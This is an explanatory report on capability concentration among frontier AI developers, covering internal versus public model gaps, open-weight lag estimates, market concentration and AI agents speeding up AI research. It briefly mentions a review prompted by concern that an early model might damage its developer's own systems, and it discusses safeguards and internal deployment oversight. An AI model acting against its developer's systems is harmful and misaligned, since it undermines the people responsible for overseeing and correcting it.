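# Capability concentration among frontier AI developers and the competitive cost of restricted access

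## Who can use which AI models, and what is a capability gap?

Capability concentration means that a few companies hold the most capable AI models and everyone else works with weaker ones. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that write text and computer code and can operate other software. Their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer sets by training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

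Staff at frontier AI developers often use a new model for weeks or months before customers can. Some customers get a stronger version than others, and a few models may never go on sale. How much this matters depends on how much better the withheld models are and on who lacks access to them.

### From training to public release

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to turn the model into an assistant that solves problems and follows instructions. Developers also add safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring that stop the model from helping with dangerous or forbidden tasks. Many keep a "helpful-only" version without these safeguards for research and testing.

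Internal use comes next, when the developer puts the model to work inside the company. Researchers disagree about what counts. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that are also on sale, even if they do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data. The wider sense is more useful here because a developer can get more out of a model than its customers do, even when both have the same one.

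A model used inside the company can do more partly because of what the company connects it to. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal system may read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. An outside customer's chatbot can't do any of this on the developer's servers.

During or after internal use, the developer may let outside testers examine the model. For example, the blogger miclchen reports in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of those weeks on active testing. Selected partners may get access next, and then the public, meaning any paying or registered user. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, anyone can download and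 run this "open-weight" model, and the developer cannot take it back.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company gave its staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, prompted by concern that it might damage Anthropic's own systems. Six weeks later, in April, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It decided against general release largely because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public got a model of the same class on June 9, fifteen weeks after staff got access to Mythos Preview, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a later model with new safeguards.

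On the same day, Anthropic gave its security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. This is tiered access, in which selected users get a stronger or less restricted model than the public. OpenAI also does this, giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

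A model can stop at any of these stages. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) used it as an example of a system that would stay inside the company for months. Stix and colleagues expected that some advanced systems would only ever be used inside the companies that built them. By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release at all, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

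Another stage may soon be added near the start. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period during which a developer may not use a newly trained model to help build the next one. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), the proposed period is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.) Such a rule would restrict the developer's own researchers first, whereas most restrictions fall on outsiders.

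### Four gaps

A capability gap is the difference in what two models can do, measured by test scores or by the work they can complete. People use the phrase for at least four comparisons.

| Gap | Stronger side | Weaker side | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading against rival developer | The leader's best model | A competitor's best model | The competitor trains a better one |
| Closed against open-weight | Models that only the developer and its chosen hosts can run | Models that anyone can download | Open-weight developers catch up, or a leader publishes its weights |
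| Internal against public | Models in use inside the developer | The best model on general sale | The developer releases sooner |
| Users against non-users | Organisations that use the best models open to them | Organisations that do not | The organisation changes its policy, budget or habits |

The fourth gap can exist without any difference between developers. For example, two law firms can buy the same models at the same prices, but one may forbid its lawyers to use any of them.

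Arguments about the subject suffer most from confusing the second and third gaps. The research group Epoch AI found in spring 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. That comparison leaves out models that only a developer's staff could use. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* put undisclosed models about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. The think tank gave no basis for this figure, so the figure deserves little weight. If it is roughly right, someone working with open-weight models was about six months behind an engineer inside a leading company.

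The gaps can also move in opposite directions. If the leading developers stopped releasing new models and kept improving them in private, open-weight models would soon catch up with the models on sale, and a chart of public models would show that gap disappearing. But the gap between open-weight models and the best models in existence could be growing, and nobody outside the leading developers could measure it.

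### Five ways insiders get better access

An insider, meaning an employee of a frontier developer, can have better access than an outsider for five separate reasons.

- Non-release: the developer never puts the model on general sale, as with Claude Mythos Preview.
- Delayed release: OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and, by the America First Policy Institute's account, officially released it four months later.
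- Safeguards: at its launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.
- Cost and rate limits (caps on how much a user may run): Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens of Fable 5's output, a token being a short piece of text, and planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only the first two weeks.
- Better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities: Google's engineers have had a coding assistant, "Gemini for Google", that the company trained on its own private data and, as AI Frontiers noted, kept for internal use.

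These are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. A customer with more money can pay a high price but still can't buy a model that is not for sale. Some delay is also needed to finish the product. The America First Policy Institute lists what staff do in the weeks before a release: they train the model to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve it on important tasks.

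The effect of safeguards is the hardest to judge from the outside because it varies so much between users. Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, and the company considered Fable 5 effectively equal to Mythos 5 in those sessions. But that figure is an average over all users. A programmer building a shop's website would probably never notice the safeguards, while a molecular biologist would have been using Opus 4.8 for much of the launch period.

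The last item on the list, which researchers call elicitation, covers further training on chosen examples and scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to check its work. The same weights can perform quite differently with and without scaffolding. When Anthropic had its models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, a file for keeping notes helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. This suggests that good elicitation can help a stronger model more, though one game tested by the developer is thin evidence. If so, insiders with both a stronger model and good technique would benefit from the model itself and from the larger improvement that technique brings to it.

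### Lag in months and gap in capability

Lag is the time a weaker group of models takes to reach the level that the strongest had reached earlier. On a chart with time along the bottom and capability up the side, lag is the horizontal distance between two curves and the capability gap is the vertical distance. The two are tied together by the speed of progress: at a steady speed,

gap = speed × lag.

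If a leader's models gain 1 point a month on some test and a follower reaches each level three months later, the follower trails by 3 points. If the leader's pace then doubles to 2 points a month and the lag stays at three months, the gap grows to 6 points. It grows by 1 point a month for three months, because the follower is still repeating the leader's slower progress, and then stays at 6. Someone who tracks only the lag would miss this change.

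If the gap had instead stayed at 3 points while the rate of progress doubled, the lag would have fallen from three months to six weeks. So a report that a follower has "halved its lag" can be true even if the follower's models are no closer to the leader's in capability.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its analysis as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

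Saying that a 6-point gap is twice a 3-point gap assumes that every point represents the same amount of ability. Test scores, unlike degrees Celsius, don't have this property, and *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability does. For example, Epoch AI described a gap of around 7 points on its own index in an earlier analysis as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. Its spring 2026 table puts the same two models less than 3 points apart, presumably because Epoch had recalculated the scale in between. Lags mostly avoid this problem because measuring one only requires judging when the follower reached a level that the leader had reached before.

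A follower may also be close to the leader on one measure and far behind on another. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before further training. It is a good research tool, but it does not capture what the model later learns from reinforcement learning, so two developers could match each other on loss and still sell very different products.

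Both numbers are therefore needed. Lag is easier to measure and to compare across years, but the gap better reflects a user's experience, because someone using the weaker model cares more about which tasks it will fail at today than about when it will catch up.

### Whom a restriction shuts out

"Restricted access" can mean shutting out any of several groups, and the bill goes to a different place each time.

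An employer that restricts its own staff's access to AI models loses some of their output. A frontier developer that does this also slows work on its next model, which is the purpose of a waiting period. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of staff access based on need, so the restriction need not cover everyone.

When a developer refuses customers, it gives up sales. How much the customers lose depends on the first of the four gaps. They will switch to a rival if one sells something nearly as good, but they have no comparable alternative when the leader is far ahead.

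Rivals are harder to screen out, because their requests can look much like a customer's. Developers fear distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs to gain some of the same abilities. Fable 5 came with a filter that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so when the filter is wrong, a paying user who was doing something else gets a response from Opus 4.8 instead.

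Nationality rules affect all these groups. The America First Policy Institute estimates that foreign nationals make up over half of the researchers at top AI companies, so a ban on foreign users also excludes many of the developer's own staff, as a US government order to Anthropic did in June 2026.

Outside researchers are few and buy little, so a developer that turns them away loses almost no revenue. But nobody then makes the independent checks those researchers would have made on the model, and everyone who would have relied on the results is worse off.

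## How large are the gaps today, and are they growing?

Researchers have measured the gap between closed and open-weight models more often than any other, because anyone can test both kinds. Their estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months. Much of the variation comes from which tests they use and how they decide when one model has caught up with another.

### One scale from many tests

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, can't track AI models for long. Early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and later ones score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one number. The method comes from the statistics of exams. Every model gets an ability, every benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and a computer picks the values that best reproduce the scores that models really obtained,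 using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with ability. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. If one model scored 90% on an easy benchmark and another scored 50% on a hard one, results from models that took both show how much harder the second benchmark is. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

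The scores are uncertain by several points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that gives the index better-justified uncertainty estimates.

### Open-weight models on general indexes

Between January 2023 and October 2025, open-weight models took an average of 3.5 months to match the best closed models' scores, according to Epoch AI (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B tied with the best closed model when it came out in July 2024, so there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

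For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. Epoch treated an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

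The increase from three months to four is weak evidence of growth. Four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval, and Epoch used a different procedure for the second estimate. The gap in points barely changed, from 7 (interval 0 to 14) to 8 (7 to 11).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a similar gap, 4.4 months, from a different kind of data: time horizons from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that it completes in half its attempts. Mozilla advocates open models, so it has an interest in reporting a small gap, but its estimate is slightly longer than Epoch's. Closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means the best closed model could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model could.

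In the most recent calculation, dated December 3, 2026, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) took each major open-weight release's score on another combined index and found when a closed model on public sale had first reached it. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the lag was 64 days. By December 3 it was 93 days, because no open-weight developer had released a better model. The lag is lowest at release and grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so an average over all dates, like Epoch's for 2026, will be higher than the lag at release.

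The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind the frontier when it was released on December 1. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind in 2024. Users who can't or won't run Chinese models may be further from the frontier than they were two years ago, though that comparison is based on two models.

Extending trend lines has worked badly. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* projected from one popular index that open-weight models' lag would reach zero on that date, but Raschka found a lag of 93 days for the same date. As a caveat, Doubleword's post also reported that the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, while in most other areas the lag had grown moderately.

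### Does each generation catch up faster?

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues against looking for a continuous trend, because each benchmark is useful only until models master it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) split the history of language models into three eras, chose benchmarks suited to each, and ran most of the tests themselves. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match each era's first leading closed model.

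In the early era, Llama 3.1-405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo after well over a year. In the era of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

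The trend rests on only three eras, and the lag depends on which model starts each era. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the firm's tests. OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up, together releasing a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. The 8.5-month lag in the reasoning era was therefore about 2.2 release intervals, and the 4.8-month lag in the agent era was about 2.9. Open-weight developers now match the first model of an era sooner than they used to, but the leaders make at least as many releases in that time as they did before.

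The firm's staff still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though the open-weight Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. They put this down partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to public benchmarks, which developers can train their models to do well on.

### Private tests and cybersecurity

Benchmark questions posted online can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, which raises the model's score on that test more than its ability on other tasks. The newsletter Interconnects argues that Chinese developers can currently keep up on any test they can reproduce as a training exercise.

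Private benchmarks, whose questions the tester keeps secret, limit both problems. In spring 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by 8 to 10 months on eight private benchmarks, compared with 4 to 6 months on nine public ones. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given score, measured at several score levels on each benchmark. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag had been shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

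Some of the difference may be an artefact of the testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up at the host lowers the score. Secret tests also tend to cover different skills from public ones. But hosting faults alone can't easily explain a gap that nearly doubles when the questions are secret.

In a second example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October to put 60% of the weight on tests with private questions or held-out answers. The change widened the leading closed model's margin over the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The company replaced several tests at the same time, so the hidden questions and answers can't explain the whole increase. The margin also varied widely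 by task. Kimi scored 34% on a set of scientific research tasks, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra, but it beat every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in mid-2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's tests of open-weight models from 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag had shrunk. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it had only a few such simulations and did little to bring out the open-weight models' full ability.

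By October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed an estimated lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 on a cybersecurity version of the Epoch index. Because the tests differ, the two results don't prove that the lag grew again over the summer. It may still have grown, because in April Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before those jumps.

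### Why the estimates disagree

Three sources reach different but valid results for how far Llama 3.1-405B lagged closed models, because they measure lag differently. Epoch allows for measurement error and puts the lag at release at zero, since the model was statistically tied with the best closed model. Raschka compares exact scores and gets 71 days. SemiAnalysis measures how long it took to catch up with one chosen model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and identifies Llama 3.1-405B as the model that did so, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than a year old.

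All the estimates are also backward-looking. A four-month lag means that today's best open-weight model is about as good as the best closed model was four months ago, but it doesn't guarantee that an open-weight model will match today's best closed model four months from now. After a sudden jump by the leaders, the wait could be much longer, and nobody can measure it until it is over.

The best estimate of the lag depends on how it will be used. The shorter estimates are reasonable for someone choosing a model for routine programming, since open-weight models have gained most in coding. For unfamiliar work, or for predicting when a dangerous ability will be free to download, the private tests and Epoch's stricter rule are better guides, and they suggest a lag of between six and ten months. The short end also matters for dangerous abilities, because defenders have to be ready for the earliest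 plausible date.

### Models that only insiders can use

No public data series measures the gap between internal and public models. Outsiders can't run internal models, and developers don't regularly publish scores for their best unreleased model. The evidence consists of published results, insiders' accounts and release delays.

Mills reported in November 2026 that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with a version of Claude that the company had not released. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results show the minimum that internal models can do, but they don't measure the gap between those models and the ones on sale. Measuring it would require giving a public model the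 same problems, with the same tools, computing power and expert help.

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills, and some described the unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. These people are well placed to compare the two, but many of them fear the models, which may colour their descriptions. The article doesn't give a score or a length of time for the gap, so readers can't check the claim.

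Delays between training and release are easier to measure. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public got Fable 5. The four months between the announcement and release of o3 fall in the same range, while the America First Policy Institute's guess of a two-month lead is lower. These figures suggest that insiders are usually weeks or months ahead of the public.

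The shorter delay for Fable 5 does not necessarily mean a smaller gap. If progress was about twice as fast in 2026 as when OpenAI was holding back GPT-4, models improved about as much during Fable 5's 114-day delay as during GPT-4's 218-day delay. A delay also measures only how long one model waited. Developers keep training during that time, so staff may already be using the model's successor by the day it is released.

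Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Any such lead would add to the lags measured for open-weight models.

### The leading developers against each other

The leading closed model on public sale depends on the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points on the Epoch index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of Astra, and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Argon, was eight points back. Six models, including the open-weight Kimi, came first on at least one of the nine tests.

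Newer models soon replaced these, but their order remained unsettled. Raschka ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on December 3. A week earlier, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) had ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of high-value professional tasks, but judged it bad at software engineering. Although the two models held the top two places on Epoch's index, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks.

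Release dates from early 2026 show how short the lags between these companies can be. The scores are from Epoch AI's spring data.

| Developer | Model | Public release | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 156.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 5 | 156.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8 | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16 | 156.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 158.2 |

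OpenAI came within half a point of Google's score in two weeks, and Anthropic did so in eight. These differences may be noise, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3.1 Pro ran from 154 to 165. A ranking of public models also may not have shown which company was ahead, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since late February.

### How concentrated is the market?

Competition authorities ask a different question, namely how a market divides among its sellers. Their usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares. If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is

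50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800.

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is 2.6 in the example. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

By this measure, the market for AI models is fairly open. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated an index of about 1,150 from usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A market split equally among roughly nine firms would have the same index. The largest firm had 19% of usage. An index based on the number of frontier models each developer produced in 2025 was even lower, at about 490. Some of the industry's supply markets are far more concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the market for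 the machines that print the most advanced chips scores about 10,000 because one company makes them all.

The result is very different when developers are grouped by country. Akimitsu calculated a country index of about 2,977 for 2023 and about 5,539 for 2026, because by then American and Chinese developers produced nearly all the models. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models from part of the year. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000. The index has therefore risen since 2023 even if the 2026 figure is excluded, but the size of the rise is uncertain.

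The low figures for firms are weak evidence of who has the best model. The count of 164 frontier models in one year gives every model equal weight, including many that were far from the best. OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative. The data leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Chinese open-weight models made up about 66% of the traffic in July 2026. Even if one developer were a year ahead in capability, this index would stay low as long as most customers were content with cheaper models.

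### Which gaps have grown

Concentration by country has grown most clearly. The evidence for open-weight models is mixed. Epoch's two estimates are too close together to show a trend, and the lag in cybersecurity shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. The best evidence of a growing gap is that the lag has lengthened since January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks, and that Doubleword found a slow increase outside coding. This is enough to reject the claim that open-weight models are steadily catching up with the frontier, but not enough to establish that they are falling behind in every area.

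No leading developer's public models are clearly ahead of the others'. Either OpenAI or Anthropic ranks first, depending on the test. Google was further behind in October but level with them in the spring, though the two comparisons use different indexes.

We can't judge whether the gap between internal and public models has grown, because there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. Insiders describe the gap as large, and the mathematical results make that believable. A useful measurement would need scores for each developer's best internal and best public models on the same private tests and on fixed dates.

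## Why might the leading developers pull further ahead?

A developer's lead will grow if having the best model this year makes it easier to build the best one next year. The developer can spend the revenue from a strong model on more computing power, and its staff can use the model for research and for running the company. If progress speeds up, the capability gap can also widen for outsiders who stay the same number of months behind.

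### Training costs, chips and revenue

AI development has economies of scale because a developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If two companies each spend $1 billion on training, one with 100 million paying users has to recover $10 from each user, while one with 10 million has to recover $100. The larger company can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on its next model.

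Computing power is also hard to get quickly. Data centres take years to plan and build, so developers reserve chips and electricity long before they need them. A rival that raises money today may find much of the coming supply already reserved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) lists chip production, power grid expansion and the speed of connections between chips among the factors that could hold back AI progress. If they do, companies with existing reservations will be affected last. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) compares the situation to the manufacture of advanced chips, where each generation costs more to develop and fewer companies can stay at the front.

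Revenue from a good model helps pay for the computing power used to produce the next one. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 that the data covered, it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

Much of the rise in the revenue growth rate comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total, although it looks like an accelerating feedback loop. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company's growth had. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it made up most of the revenue.

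Some of the money that leading developers spend on new models comes from competitors. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, so Meta is helping to pay for Anthropic's next model while trying to catch up with Anthropic.

The loop does not have to favour whoever has the best model, though, because Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their advertising income. The size of a training run also matters less than one might expect. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 at under 10^26 training operations (single steps of arithmetic), including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Scale therefore explains why so few companies compete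 at the frontier better than it explains why any of them would pull ahead of the others.

Research now takes a large computing budget of its own. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at the company's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Over a working year of 230 days, that comes to about $550,000 per researcher. The heaviest users used $23,000 worth a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI pays only the cost of running the agents, while a laboratory that buys the same service pays the list price. Mink argues in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that budgets like this and early access to new models could reinforce each other.

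### Using the newest model to build the next one

A developer's researchers can use a new model to help build its successor before anyone outside the company has access to it. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors and people do less and less of the work. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached this point. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an earlier milestone, an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

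Both companies publish figures on how far the process has gone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) compares the more recent ones.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026: 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Total hours that agents ran, in eight-hour days, for each day of human work | Whether the agents' work was any use |
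| OpenAI, October 2026: 46% success | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished without help | Which tasks researchers chose to delegate |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026: 8 times as much code | Lines added to the company's code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | What each line was worth |
| Anthropic, August 2026: 26% led by Claude | Share of research and development work, weighted by human working time, in which Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt | How long the rest of the work took |

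eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that the 3.1 figure means agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked. This doesn't mean research went three times as fast, because six hours spent on a dead end count as much as six hours spent on a discovery. Before June, OpenAI's agents had run for fewer hours than its researchers worked, and by October they were running for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. The rise shows how quickly researchers took to the agents, but not how much the agents helped them.

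The 46% success rate comes closer to measuring results. It was 23% in March, and over the same months the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. But OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If they learned which tasks the agents fail at and stopped delegating those, the success rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved.

Anthropic itself says the eightfold increase in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa suggests this may be because AI uses more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, and because staff use it for low-stakes code that nobody would have written before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code. In March, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI,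 and the median answer was about four times as much. The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The share of Anthropic's research and development work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% by August. Claude provided some of the ratings behind the index. Even if these ratings are right, Claude's share alone isn't enough to calculate how much faster the work went, because that also depends on how long the rest took. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, the work would have gone 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

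### Bottlenecks

The general form of this calculation is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to predict how much a faster part will speed up a whole computer:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s),

where p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the researcher's work as a whole goes 1.78 times as fast. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, the overall speed-up is still only 2. Anthropic reports that it has run into this limit already: engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

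AI speeds up an organisation's research less than it speeds up its researchers, because experiments also need chips, and making researchers faster doesn't provide more of them. Kwa guesses that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of research and development. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its own figures might suggest, since a failure at any step of the research process can hold up all the others. Its reports from September and November describe several weak points:

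- Steering: over six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.
- Planning: agents did very little of the high-level planning.
- Hard engineering: agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but, as Udinmwen reports, failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is the running of a finished model.
- Judgement: researchers complained about the agents' choices and about "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work.
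- Computing power: in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had far more chips by then.

The company also expects the hardest steps to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time. It is unclear how long those steps will remain hard to automate. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining.

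Anthropic has tried to test research judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. These moments were chosen because the researcher had done badly, and in 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

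Claude performs much better when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

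### Has progress sped up?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken at face value, that would mean AI alone had raised the rate of improvement to about 1.7 times what it was before.

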